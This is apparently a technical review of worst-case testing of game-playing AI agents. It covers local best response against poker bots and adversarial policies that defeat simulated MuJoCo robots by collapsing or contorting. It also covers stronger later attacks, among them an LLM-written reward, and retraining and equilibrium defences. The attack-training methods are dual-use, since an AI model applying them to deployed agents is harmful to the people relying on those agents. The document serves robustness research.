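Being able to measure the worst case let researchers work on it directly. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, credit this measurement with enabling much of the progress in limit hold'em, which a program called Cepheus essentially solved in 2015. Cepheus needed over 900 CPU-years and 11 terabytes of storage.

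### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, players may bet any number of chips up to everything they have. In the competition version, each player starts with 200 big blinds, and the game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling therefore built a simple attacker, local best response (LBR), that looks only one action ahead.

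LBR begins with a belief about the victim's hidden cards. Before any betting, every hand that doesn't conflict with LBR's own cards is equally likely. When the victim takes an action $a$ in public situation $s$, LBR updates the probability $r(h)$ of each hand $h$ by Bayes' rule:

$$r(h) \leftarrow r(h)\,\pi_\nu(a \mid s, h),$$

and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the victim always raises with a pair of aces but raises with some weak hand only a tenth of the time, a raise makes the weak hand ten times less likely relative to the aces. LBR therefore needs the victim's action probabilities for every hand it might hold, including those it doesn't. Watching the victim play wouldn't supply these, so LBR needs something like gray-box access.

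Next, LBR estimates what its own actions are worth. It assumes that nobody will bet again after its current action, runs through all the ways the remaining face-up cards could fall, and works out its probability $w$ of winning. If the pot holds $P$ chips and staying in costs $c$, calling is worth

$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c.$$

For a bet or raise of $b$ more chips, LBR also calculates the probability $f$ that the victim folds, and its own chance $w'$ of winning against the hands that don't fold:

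$$U(b) = fP + (1-f)\bigl[w'(P+b) - (1-w')(c+b)\bigr].$$

Folding is worth zero. LBR takes the action with the highest value and repeats the whole procedure at its next turn.

Suppose the pot is 10, staying in is free and LBR has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 4. If a bet of 10 makes the victim fold 60% of the time, and LBR beats the remaining hands 25% of the time, the bet is worth $6 + 0.4 \times (5 - 7.5) = 5$. LBR therefore bets, even though it probably has the weaker hand, because this victim folds too often.

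The estimates are often wrong because they assume that betting has finished, which is usually false. But LBR uses them only to choose among legal poker actions, so its average winnings still give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling ran LBR against two older Alberta entries and the second- and third-placed programs from the 2016 competition, Slumbot and Act1. They varied the bets LBR could consider and the rounds in which it could use them. In the rows marked "last two", LBR checked or called until the third round. The results are in mbb per hand, with margins of error of about 50 to 150.

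| Bets available to LBR | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (fold or call only) | all four | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| pot-sized and all-in | last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 sizes | all four | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 sizes | last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

In its most successful setting, LBR won more than four times as much from each program as the program would have lost by folding every hand. The competition matches among the top three programs had all ended with margins below 24 mbb. Slumbot placed ahead of Act1, although LBR won more from Slumbot. This doesn't show which program is more exploitable, because LBR's winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability.

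None of these programs was superhuman. A similar program, Claudico, had lost to professionals by 91 mbb a hand in 2015, so the no-limit results are evidence about leading programs that were still weaker than the best human players.

Lisý and Bowling also traced most of the loss to the way the programs grouped hands together. The abstract games that the programs had solved almost always included pot-sized and all-in bets, so LBR was winning thousands of mbb with bets the programs had trained against.

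Another program, which Lisý and Bowling call "Full Cards", had the opposite weakness. It distinguishes every hand but models only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. When an opponent bets another amount, the program treats it as one of the bets it models. An exact best response limited to those four actions wins only 90 mbb a hand. LBR won 2,403 mbb a hand with 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, and 1,849 with only a few unfamiliar sizes. Here the attacker does win by making legal moves that the victim was not properly prepared for, much as an adversarial policy wins by taking its victim off-distribution.

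### When more options make the attacker weaker

LBR can do worse when given more options, unlike an exact best response, which can ignore the extra ones. Against the 2013 version of Hyperborean, LBR won 1,048 mbb when it could only fold or call, but 619 mbb when it could also choose from 56 bet sizes. Against Slumbot, it won 763 mbb when it could use the same 56 sizes in every round and 3,763 mbb when it could use them only from the third round on.

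This happens because LBR is greedy. Against a victim that always calls, the best plan is to wait for all the cards and then go all-in whenever the chance of winning is above half, which happens on half the hands. The attacker wins three quarters of those bets and loses one quarter, for an average profit of $\tfrac12 \times (\tfrac34 - \tfrac14) \times 200 = 50$ big blinds a hand. LBR goes all-in as soon as its chance passes one half, when later cards may still lower that chance, and earns 34. If it has to wait for the third round, it earns 49. Against opponents that can fold, a large early bet also drives them out before they have put much money in the pot.

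Timbers and colleagues object to this sensitivity and to LBR's reliance on a poker-specific rule. They cite another test in which LBR's result against one fixed policy ranged from −867 to 46 mbb depending on the bets available, so it found a weakness only with some sets of bets. They also ran LBR in limit hold'em against a player that acts at random, and it found only 65% of the player's known exploitability. A large positive result is still evidence of weakness, because the attacker did win those chips. But these problems make LBR a poor tool for ranking agents, and an especially poor one for showing that they are hard to exploit.

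### Agents built on neural networks

The programs with large measured losses stored their strategies as tables of probabilities. DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead computes a new strategy at each decision by searching a few actions ahead and using neural networks to estimate what follows. It beat 33 professionals by an average of 492 mbb over 44,852 hands. LBR lost to DeepStack in all four settings the researchers tried, by 383 to 775 mbb.

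LBR can lose that much to a program that still has a real weakness. It also lost 536 mbb to Full Cards when it had only the four familiar actions, although the exact best response under that restriction makes a profit. With 56 bet sizes, LBR won 2,403 mbb from Full Cards but lost 775 to DeepStack, so DeepStack apparently doesn't share Full Cards' trouble with unfamiliar bets. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't prove DeepStack flawless, and suggest that finding its flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

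Researchers still use LBR for this purpose. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) trained a network by self-play for four days and found it about level with Slumbot over 900,000 hands. LBR lost roughly 1,623 mbb a hand to the network, more than twice what it would have lost by folding every time, so the loss mostly reflects LBR's own mistakes.

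Both methods are hard to apply to Go. With around $10^{170}$ decision points, the game is far too large for an exact calculation, and LBR loses its main advantage because there are no hidden cards to infer. It becomes a one-move search that needs a way to value positions. In poker, LBR values positions as if the betting were over, but Timbers and colleagues note that other games have no obvious equivalent, so they trained a network to supply the estimate. The poker losses also cannot be used to estimate how exploitable an AlphaZero-style program might be. The poker programs were weakened by grouping hands and translating bets, which are shortcuts for solving a reduced version of the game, whereas an AlphaZero-style program trains on the full board with every legal move available.

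## Attacks on simulated robots

In 2020, at the leading machine-learning conference ICLR, Gleave and colleagues presented attacks on neural networks that control simulated robots. One of their adversaries won 86% of its games without ever standing up. They trained the adversaries by reinforcement learning, which requires no special knowledge of the game, whereas poker researchers had found worst-case opponents by exact calculation or with a hand-written rule.

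### The games and the victims

Both the games and the victims came from OpenAI. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues set pairs of robots against each other in the physics simulator MuJoCo to see whether simple contests would teach them complicated movements. At every time step, an agent receives the angles and velocities of its own joints, the contact forces on its body, and the position of its opponent's body and joints. It then chooses how hard to drive each of its joints. Most of the robots are humanoids, which have 17 motorised joints and must balance on two legs. The rest are "ants", which have eight motorised joints and four legs.

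There are four games:

- In Run to Goal, two robots start face to face, and each tries to be the first to reach the opposite side.
- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach the opposite side and a blocker tries to stop it.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalie, who must stay in a small area in front of the goal.
- In Sumo, two robots in a round arena try to knock each other down or push each other out. There is a humanoid version and an ant version.

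A robot normally gained 1,000 points for a win and lost 1,000 for a defeat. A blocker that stopped the runner, however, got 1,000 points if it was still standing at the end and nothing otherwise. A successful goalie earned an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for staying on its feet. Bansal and colleagues found that these bonuses made the defending look more realistic. In Sumo, both robots lost 1,000 points for a draw.

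A robot that cannot yet walk will rarely win by chance, so training began by rewarding basic skills such as standing up and moving forward, then gradually shifted to rewarding only the result of the contest. Each agent played against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, which worked better than always facing the latest one. In humanoid Sumo, agents trained only against the latest opponent won 25% of their games against agents trained in the other ways, while those whose opponents came from the more recent half of training won 63%.

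Bansal and colleagues also noticed that agents trained for a long time became good against their own opponent but did not generalise to opponents from another training run. Training several agents together in a pool helped the humanoid wrestlers but not the ants. The agents that later became victims had trained in pairs.

### How the adversaries trained

Gleave and colleagues attacked trained networks that OpenAI had released, without modifying them. Their victims were one runner, three kickers, three humanoid wrestlers and four ant wrestlers; they left out Run to Goal. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

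The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI had also used for the victims. PPO plays a batch of episodes, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions more likely. It limits each change by maximising

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min\bigl(l_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(l_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better the action at time $t$ was than the policy's usual action, and $l_t$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a good action more than 20% more likely in one round of updates does not increase the objective any further.

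The adversary received a reward only at the end of an episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Unlike the victims, it got no early help with standing and walking. Adam Gleave later told Daniel Filan, host of the research podcast AXRP, that he had not expected this to work, because a new network almost never beats a capable victim and so has little to learn from. His co-author Michael Dennis kept trying until it worked.

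For each victim, the team trained five adversaries from different random starting points and kept the best. That adversary then played 1,000 episodes, enough to measure its win rate to within about three percentage points. For comparison, the victims also faced the normal opponents OpenAI had trained, an opponent that moved at random, and one that applied no force to its joints.

### What happened in each game

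The best-known result comes from the game You Shall Not Pass. The adversarial blocker drops to the ground and contorts its body, and the runner often falls over with nobody in its way. The adversary won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, adds that the adversary never touches the runner. OpenAI had released only one runner for this game, so the 86% win rate was measured against a single victim.

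The adversarial goalie in Kick and Defend also collapses and doesn't try to block the ball. The kicker often misses the ball and sometimes falls over. Against most of the three kickers, the adversary won more often than any normal goalie did.

In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the adversary could not lie down. It learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. The first victim usually fell over while trying to tackle it, and the adversary won 87% of episodes. It won 63% against the second victim and 44% against the third, in both cases less than the best normal opponent. In Sumo Ants, the adversary won at most 12% of episodes against any of the four victims.

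Filan asked Gleave how an adversarial policy differs from directly altering the victim's input, since both change a list of joint positions. Gleave replied that the adversary's body limits what it can show the victim. Limbs cannot pass through each other, joints bend only so far, and a goalie that leaves its area loses. The attack worked less well in Sumo, where the rules forbade falling over, which suggests that such limits matter.

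### Hiding the adversary from the victim

An adversary lying on the ground could still win by getting in the victim's way. To test this, Gleave and colleagues made "masked" victims. A masked victim has the same network as the original, but its input for the opponent's position is fixed at a typical starting value. Physical contact still affects it.

In You Shall Not Pass, masking makes the runner worse against a normal blocker, as expected, and the blocker's win rate rises from 47% to 78%. But against the adversary, masking raises the runner's win rate from 14% to 99%. The adversary uses the same policy in both cases, so the runner must be falling because of what it observes about the other body. Gleave and colleagues report a similar but weaker pattern in the other games.

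These results form a cycle. Runners play only blockers, so the cycle has four members:

- The adversary beats the runner 86% of the time.
- The runner beats the normal blocker 53% of the time.
- The normal blocker beats the masked runner 78% of the time.
- The masked runner beats the adversary 99% of the time.

Gleave and colleagues found this surprising because the human versions of these games look transitive, in that professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs. They advise against relying on methods, such as self-play, that assume transitivity.

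As in rock-paper-scissors, a player can protect itself by randomising. Suppose the runner chooses at random before each episode whether to use the mask, leaving it off two thirds of the time. It then wins $\tfrac23 \times 14 + \tfrac13 \times 99 \approx 42$% of episodes against the adversary and $\tfrac23 \times 53 + \tfrac13 \times 22 \approx 43$% against the normal blocker. Its worst result against these two blockers rises from 14% to 42%. A new adversary trained against the mixture might still do better than either blocker.

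An agent can do better with less information because a trained network, unlike an ideal reasoner, cannot simply ignore whatever doesn't help. It has learned to respond to the opponent's posture because that helps against ordinary opponents, and it keeps responding when the posture is misleading. Gleave and colleagues conclude that a larger set of observations may improve normal performance while giving an attacker more to exploit.

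### Unfamiliar opponents

The masking test shows which inputs cause the failure, but not whether any unfamiliar opponent would cause it. The random and lifeless opponents test this, since both behave unlike a trained robot. They won less than 1% of episodes in You Shall Not Pass and in both versions of Sumo. The runner can therefore handle a blocker that simply collapses, and its failure against the adversarial blocker depends on the particular way that blocker collapses.

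The results in Kick and Defend are less clear, because the random and lifeless goalies won as many as 30% to 50% of episodes. The goalie wins whenever the ball stays out of the goal, so some of the kicker's failures may be ordinary misses and others may come from confusion. Gleave and colleagues report that their adversaries won much more often than these goalies, but a goalie that does nothing already achieves a good part of that success.

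Weights & Biases' *Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Settings*, an informal rerun of the published code, suggests that the victim may fall because it does not see the side-to-side movement it expects from normal blockers and goalies. This explanation does not fit the result for the lifeless blocker, which doesn't move from side to side either but almost never wins.

Gleave told Filan his guess was that victims learn cues that work only within the normal range. A kicker might learn that the direction a goalie faces predicts which way it will dive, and adjust its step to kick the other way. If a goalie twists its body much further than the kicker has seen before, the same adjustment could become large enough to throw the kicker off balance. This would explain why posture matters and why masking helps. Gleave said he did not think anyone understood the mechanism well.

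Later experiments by a different group fit the idea that adversaries win mainly through their posture. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained adversaries by Gleave and colleagues' method for comparison with their own. They then blinded the adversaries by setting everything an adversary observes about its victim to zero. In You Shall Not Pass, blinding cut the normal blocker's win rate from 38% to 1%, since it could no longer see the runner it had to stop, but cut the adversary's only from 56% to 48%. The adversary hardly needed to see its victim, so it must have been doing much the same thing in every episode. In Sumo Humans, however, the blinded adversary stopped winning altogether and mostly drew. For Kick and Defend, Bui and colleagues give identical figures with and without blinding for all five methods they compare. This looks like a copying error, so those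 figures are poor evidence either way.

Gleave also pointed out to Filan that the victims resist other disturbances, referring to an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues pushed a Sumo agent with simulated wind. At the weakest force, it stayed up for an average of 372 time steps, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. At the strongest force, the averages were 123 and 95. But the Sumo agent received zeros in place of information about an opponent, much like a masked victim, so the experiment shows that it had good balance but not that it could handle strange observations of another robot.

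### Inside the victims' networks

Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activations in the victims' networks, the values that the units inside a network take while it processes an observation. Each time step gave a list $x$ of 128 numbers. They described the activations from games against a normal opponent with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters:

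$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

Each cluster $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, a shape $\Sigma_k$ and a weight $w_k$. A high $p(x)$ means the network is in a state common in normal games. The team then averaged $\log p(x)$ over 20,000 time steps against each of the other opponents.

Adversaries produced the least likely activations in the victim's network of any opponent, and those produced by the random opponent were slightly more likely. Activations against other normal opponents were nearly as likely as those in fresh data from the original opponent, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as those against the random opponent.

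The victim's unlikely activations confirm that adversaries push its network off-distribution, but they don't explain why the adversaries win. The random opponent induced activations almost as unlikely as the adversary did, but won under 1% of episodes in three of the four games. In Sumo Humans, even competent opponents from other training runs induced unlikely activations, so a detector that flagged every unlikely activation would raise false alarms during ordinary matches.

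The team also plotted the activations with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a flat map and keeps neighbours together where possible. For one of the kickers, activations against the adversary, the random goalie and a normal goalie fell into clearly separate regions, and those against the adversary were the most spread out. The team tried eight values for the map's main setting and chose the one that looked clearest, so the map is better as an illustration than as a measurement.

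### Ants and humanoids

Image classifiers are easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions. Gleave and colleagues predicted that the same would hold for victim policies. A humanoid's position takes 24 numbers to describe, seven for the location and orientation of its body and one for each motorised joint, while an ant's takes 15. As predicted, the adversary won more often in Sumo Humans, between 44% and 87% of the time, than in Sumo Ants, where it won at most 12%.

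A simple calculation shows why dimensions might matter. Suppose a unit in the network adds up its $n$ inputs with weights $w_i$, and an attacker can shift every input by $\epsilon$ in the most damaging direction. The sum then changes by

$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|,$$

which grows in proportion to $n$ if the weights are of similar size. Going from 15 inputs to 24 makes the largest possible change 60% bigger. That is a modest increase beside the gap in win rates, and image classifiers have thousands of inputs.

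Ants are also more stable than humanoids, as Gleave acknowledged to Filan, because they stand on four legs and have a lower centre of mass. An ant can stay up by holding its joints still, whereas a humanoid has to balance all the time. An attack that works by making its victim fall over should therefore do worse against ants, regardless of how many numbers describe their bodies. Filan suggested separating the two explanations by matching an ant adversary against a humanoid victim. Gleave thought it a good experiment, but OpenAI had not trained any agents for mixed matches, and his team had used only OpenAI's released agents so that nobody could blame the results on badly trained victims.

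Tuning may have widened the gap, because Gleave and colleagues chose several training settings by random search on Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans and used the same settings for the ants.

The low win rate also does not establish that the ants are robust. In Bui and colleagues' tests, a normal opponent won 39% of Sumo Ants matches and the adversary only 10%. The adversary's training therefore stopped far short of a best response, and its win rate doesn't show how exploitable the ants are. Comparing ants with humanoids shows which victims this attack can beat, but one pair of bodies is not enough to conclude that dimensionality is the reason.

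### What counted as a win

In both games where the adversary lies down, its side wins by default. A blocker wins if the runner falls over by itself, and a goalie wins if the kicker never reaches the ball. The adversary therefore only has to make the victim fail, while an adversarial kicker would then also have to score. Gleave told Filan that his team had tried adversarial kickers in early experiments but concentrated on goalies, which seemed to work a little better. He suspected that adversarial kickers exist but are harder to find, because reinforcement learning is bad at discovering plans with two separate steps.

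Gleave and colleagues left out Run to Goal because it differs from You Shall Not Pass only in how an agent wins. That difference matters here because an adversary in Run to Goal has to reach the far side itself, so one that stayed on the ground could never win, even if its victim fell every time.

Gleave and colleagues also changed a rule in Sumo to allow attacks without contact. Under OpenAI's rules, the match is a draw if a wrestler falls before its opponent has touched it, but they counted this as a win for the wrestler left standing. The change helps the adversary, but the victim should still have learned not to fall over untouched, because in training it lost 1,000 points for a draw, the same as for a defeat. Likewise, the runner in You Shall Not Pass lost 1,000 points for being stopped, whether or not the blocker was still on its feet.

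The rewards could also have made the normal opponents look weaker than they were. OpenAI's blockers and goalies had learned to stay standing as well as to win, whereas the adversary was free to collapse. If this explained the gap between 86% and 47%, further training on wins alone should have improved the normal opponents. Gleave said that his team used its attack method to train opponents that had already learned to play, and that they got no better. They did not find the weakness that an adversary trained from scratch had found.

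### Results from other groups

Bui and colleagues provide the most useful check on the original numbers because they retrained the adversaries and played 1,000 rounds of each game. The table compares their results with those of Gleave and colleagues.

| Game | Normal opponent wins (Bui) | Adversary wins (Bui) | Adversary wins or draws (Bui) | Adversary wins (Gleave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 56% | 86% |
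| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 49% | – |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 61% | 44–87% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 41% | at most 12% |

In both the original and newer tests, the adversary does better than a normal opponent in You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend, and much worse in Sumo Ants. But its advantage in You Shall Not Pass is smaller in the newer tests, at 18 points compared with 39 in the original ones.

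The normal blocker's win rate also fell, from 47% to 38%, which is too large a drop to be chance over 1,000 games between the same two agents, so something in the set-up must have differed. Bui and colleagues' adversaries may also have been weaker. Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five, while Bui and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method and had less reason to optimize it. The 86% shows how badly the runner can do, but someone who repeats the attack may not reach it.

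In Sumo Humans, much of the difference probably comes from the changed rule. Bui and colleagues attribute the many draws in Sumo to victims that fall to the ground without touching their opponent. This is a draw under OpenAI's rules but a win for the adversary under Gleave and colleagues' rules. If most of the adversary's draws ended this way, its win rate under the changed rule would be close to 61%, well within the original range.

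The Weights & Biases rerun gives weaker support. Its goalies again collapsed and flailed, and its wrestlers knelt and leaned back. In the recorded matches against the adversarial goalie, the kicker failed about as often as it scored, which agrees with the 48% in the table. The adversary again did better in Sumo Humans than in Sumo Ants. But the author used the original code, judged the behaviour from a few videos, and warned that training might not have finished.

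### What the attack says about self-play

In theory, self-play should have brought the victims close to an equilibrium, but Gleave told Filan that it had stopped at a local one. There is good evidence for this, since the normal opponents did not improve with more training, while a very different policy, which curls up on the ground, did much better.

A local equilibrium of this kind can last because the victim has no incentive to fix a weakness that no opponent exploits. Filan noted that when an agent plays copies of itself, the copies also share its blind spots. An adversary starts with random weights, so it doesn't inherit them. It also trains against one unchanging victim for 20 million steps. Gleave regards this as closer to fictitious play than to ordinary self-play, where the opponent changes before the learner has made much progress.

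Gleave accepts, up to a point, the objection that a frozen agent will eventually lose to anyone who can practise against it for long enough. He told Filan that if an opponent could play him at chess repeatedly and wipe his memory after each game, they would probably find a move that made him do something stupid every time. He thinks an agent should be able to learn from such a mistake, but reinforcement learning is slow, and a robot could lose many penalty shoot-outs before it adapted. Learning doesn't fully protect the victim either. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train an imitation of the victim and practise on that, or buy a copy of a commercial product and keep restoring its factory settings.

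The attack took surprisingly little training, and the winning behaviour looks surprisingly little like play. Gleave observes that the victims did well on average against both normal and random opponents, and that a person looking for their worst case would be unlikely to think of these adversaries, which don't look challenging to humans. He recommends attacking safety-critical agents in this way before anyone relies on them. Further training against an adversary taught victims to resist it, but repeating the attack then produced a new way to beat them.

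The victims were not very good at their games, although Gleave and colleagues fairly called them state of the art for simulated robots at the time. The kicker failed in up to half of its attempts against a lifeless goalie. Gleave told Filan that the robots were "not about to win the World Cup", and that it was still an open question whether the attack would work on an agent as strong as AlphaGo.

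## Defences and stronger attacks after 2019

The obvious defence against an adversary is to train the victim against it. Gleave and colleagues tried this on the runner in You Shall Not Pass. They fine-tuned the runner (continued training its existing network) with the same algorithm and settings that had produced the adversary, but this time the adversary stayed fixed while the runner learned.

In single training, the runner faced only the adversary. In dual training, it faced either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random before each episode. Both methods cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%.

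Single training made the runner forget how to play against the normal blocker. Old and new skills share the same weights, and nothing in the new episodes rewarded the runner for keeping the old ones. Dual training caused less forgetting, but the normal blocker still won 57% of the time, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues suspect that the original runner relied on cues that help against normal blockers but are easy to manipulate. If so, a runner that stopped using them would become harder to fool but slightly worse at ordinary play.

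The team then trained new adversaries against the two retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had won against the original runner, and they could beat the original runner too. The first adversary never touched the runner, but the new ones lay flat on the ground and tripped it. Gleave and colleagues count this as partial success, because the attacker could no longer win by confusing the runner and had to get in its way. Tripping is closer to real blocking, but the retrained runners still lost at least as often once an attacker trained against them, so the 10% figure alone would have been misleading.

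### Giving the adversary a better training signal

The original adversary received a reward only for winning, which tells it nothing about where the victim is weak. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus at every step for disturbing the victim. Their attacker sees the victim's observations and actions but not its network, and trains two networks of its own during play. $H$ predicts the victim's next observation from its current observation and both players' actions. $F$ predicts what the victim does when it sees a given observation. For a possible action $a_\alpha$ at time $t$, the bonus is

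$$L_{ad} = \lVert F(\hat o) - a_\nu^{t+1}\rVert - \lVert \hat o - o_\nu^{t+1}\rVert, \qquad \hat o = H(o_\nu^t, a_\nu^t, a_\alpha).$$

Here $o_\nu^{t+1}$ and $a_\nu^{t+1}$ are the victim's recorded next observation and action. The bonus is large when a small change in the victim's observation would cause a large change in its action, the same kind of sensitivity that adversarial images exploit. A weight on the bonus rises when the victim's action depends heavily on what it sees of the adversary. The attacker estimates this dependence from the gradients of $F$.

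Wu and colleagues attacked the runner that OpenAI had released and an agent they had trained themselves for Roboschool Pong. Averaged over eight training runs, their adversary won about 60% of games in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 50% for the original attack, and 100% in Pong, compared with 90%. In You Shall Not Pass it reached 50% after 11 million steps, while the original attack took 20 million. With a constant weight instead of a changing one, the adversary did no better than the original attack, and with random importance scores it won about 40%. Replacing $F$ with the victim's real network made almost no difference, so access to the victim's network weights would have helped this attacker little.

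Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, changed the adversary's goal. Maximising its own reward hurts the victim only if the game is zero-sum, and many training set-ups are not. In StarCraft II, for example, agents may earn points for destroying enemy units or collecting resources, and an adversary can gather resources without doing the victim any harm. The new adversary therefore maximises

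$$V_\alpha(s) - V_\nu(s),$$

its own expected future reward minus the victim's. The attacker has to know the victim's rewards, which it can often work out from events in the game, but it doesn't need the victim's observations. In a strictly zero-sum game $V_\nu = -V_\alpha$, so the difference is just $2V_\alpha$ and the change has no effect.

The table shows the share of games the adversary won in Guo and colleagues' tests, calculated from how often the victims won or drew. For the last column, they blinded the victim by setting everything it observes about the adversary to zero.

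| Game | Attack by Gleave and colleagues | Attack by Guo and colleagues | Same attack, victim blinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52% | 74% | 2% |
| Sumo Humans | 35% | 47% | 33% |
| Sumo Ants | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| StarCraft II | 36% | 98% | 76% |

The largest gain was in StarCraft II, where the new attack won 98% of games, averaged over training runs, compared with 31% for the original attack. Against a blinded victim, the new adversary still won 76% of games, while the original attack's win rate fell to 2%. Most of the new adversary's success therefore doesn't depend on what the victim sees of it, and it may simply play StarCraft better than the victim does. The victim was also not especially strong. It won 46% of its games against a regular opponent, and later retraining raised that to 83%. The 98% win rate is therefore weaker evidence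 about capable video-game agents than it first appears.

In Sumo Ants, the new adversary rarely won but avoided defeat in about 88% of matches. It jumped to the ground before making contact, which the rules count as a draw. The choice of objective probably explains this. An ant loses 1,000 points for either a draw or a defeat, and a winner gains 1,000. An adversary trained only on its own points therefore gains nothing by drawing instead of losing. When the objective is the difference between the two ants' scores, a draw is worth 0 and a defeat −2,000.

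Bui and colleagues kept the difference in rewards and added a prediction of the victim's next action to the adversary's observations. The prediction comes from a network that learns to imitate the victim while the adversary trains.

In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write the adversary's reward. GPT-4o proposes four reward functions, the adversary trains briefly with each, and GPT-4o then picks the best one and uses its results to propose four more. Four rounds of this were enough. A separate policy then looks for critical states, where replacing the victim's action with a random one does the most damage, and the adversary trains further with a bonus for disturbing the victim in those states. This last stage added between three and eight percentage points to every attack they tried it on, including the older ones.

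| Task | Attack by Gleave and colleagues | Attack by Guo and colleagues | Attack by Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 91% |
| Merging onto a highway | 33% | 38% | 60% |
| Leaving a highway | 28% | 41% | 55% |
| Car cutting in from a ramp | 27% | 33% | 54% |

Some of the improvement may be ordinary skill, because the reward for Sumo Humans includes points for standing upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, which a normal wrestler should also learn to do. The driving results are harder to interpret. In a separate test, the driving victims failed 39% to 43% of the time even when nobody altered their actions, so it is unclear how much of the 54% to 60% is due to the adversary. Driving is also partly cooperative, so a failure may not be the victim's mistake.

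Jiang and colleagues distinguish their work from *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2024), which also presents a provable defence. They say its attack limits how far the adversary's behaviour deviates to make the attack harder to detect rather than more effective.

You Shall Not Pass is the best game for comparing these attacks, because OpenAI released only one runner and all the groups probably attacked it. The original attack won 86% of games in its inventors' tests and between 50% and 56% in four later tests. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to starting conditions. They averaged eight runs, whereas the 86% came from the best of five. The newer attacks reached 60%, 74% and 85%, so none beat the original figure. Since 2019, attacks on this runner have improved mainly in reliability, and an attacker now needs fewer attempts to find a strong adversary.

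### Retraining against the stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues also retrained their two victims against the new adversary alone. Both then beat it in more than 95% of games. Against a regular opponent, however, the retrained runner won an average of only 16% of games, down from about half before retraining, and the retrained Pong agent won 41%. Gleave and colleagues had seen the same forgetting after single training. Wu and colleagues suspected that training against a mixture of opponents would prevent it. They don't report a new attack on either retrained victim.

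Guo and colleagues did use a mixture, and the forgetting disappeared. After retraining, their runner won 93% of games against the new adversary and 59% against a regular blocker, which it had beaten 60% of the time before. The retrained StarCraft agent did much better against regular opponents than the original did. Retraining therefore need not cause the nine-point drop that Gleave and colleagues found, though the two teams used different adversaries and may also have used different opponents.

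In their main experiments, they again ran no fresh attack on the retrained victims, but they did swap adversaries between them. A StarCraft agent that had retrained against the original attack won or drew 87% of its games against that adversary and only 4% against the newer one. In Kick and Defend, the figures were 73% and 35%. Victims that had retrained against the newer adversary won or drew at least 66% of games against both adversaries in every environment. Guo and colleagues conclude that developers should retrain against the strongest adversary available. Neither adversary had trained against the retrained victims, so these tests were easier than a fresh attack, but the StarCraft agent retrained against the original attack still lost almost every game to the newer adversary.

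### A defence that aims for equilibrium

Gleave and colleagues hoped that repeated fine-tuning might eventually protect a victim against many kinds of adversary. They also suggested training with a growing pool of agents, where each agent faces a fixed opponent for a long time. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple form of repeated retraining, in which victim and adversary take turns learning to beat each other's current version. Training failed to converge even in simple games, and the resulting agents were still vulnerable. Alternating training can make both sides cycle through strategies, as self-play can in rock-paper-scissors.

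The method that Guo and colleagues propose, also called PATROL, tries to find an equilibrium directly. It keeps a small pool of policies for each side, two per side in the main experiments. In every round, each policy trains against whichever opponent in the pool currently does best against it. After the last round, the policies play one another, and the strongest on each side becomes the final agent. Training is meant to shrink the gap

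$$V(\pi_1^u, \pi_2) - V(\pi_1, \pi_2^v),$$

where $V$ is player 1's expected reward, $\pi_1^u$ is the pool's strongest opponent for $\pi_2$, and $\pi_2^v$ is its strongest opponent for $\pi_1$. If these two were exact best responses, the gap would be NashConv. Because they come from a pool of two, the gap may be close to zero while a much stronger opponent exists outside the pool.

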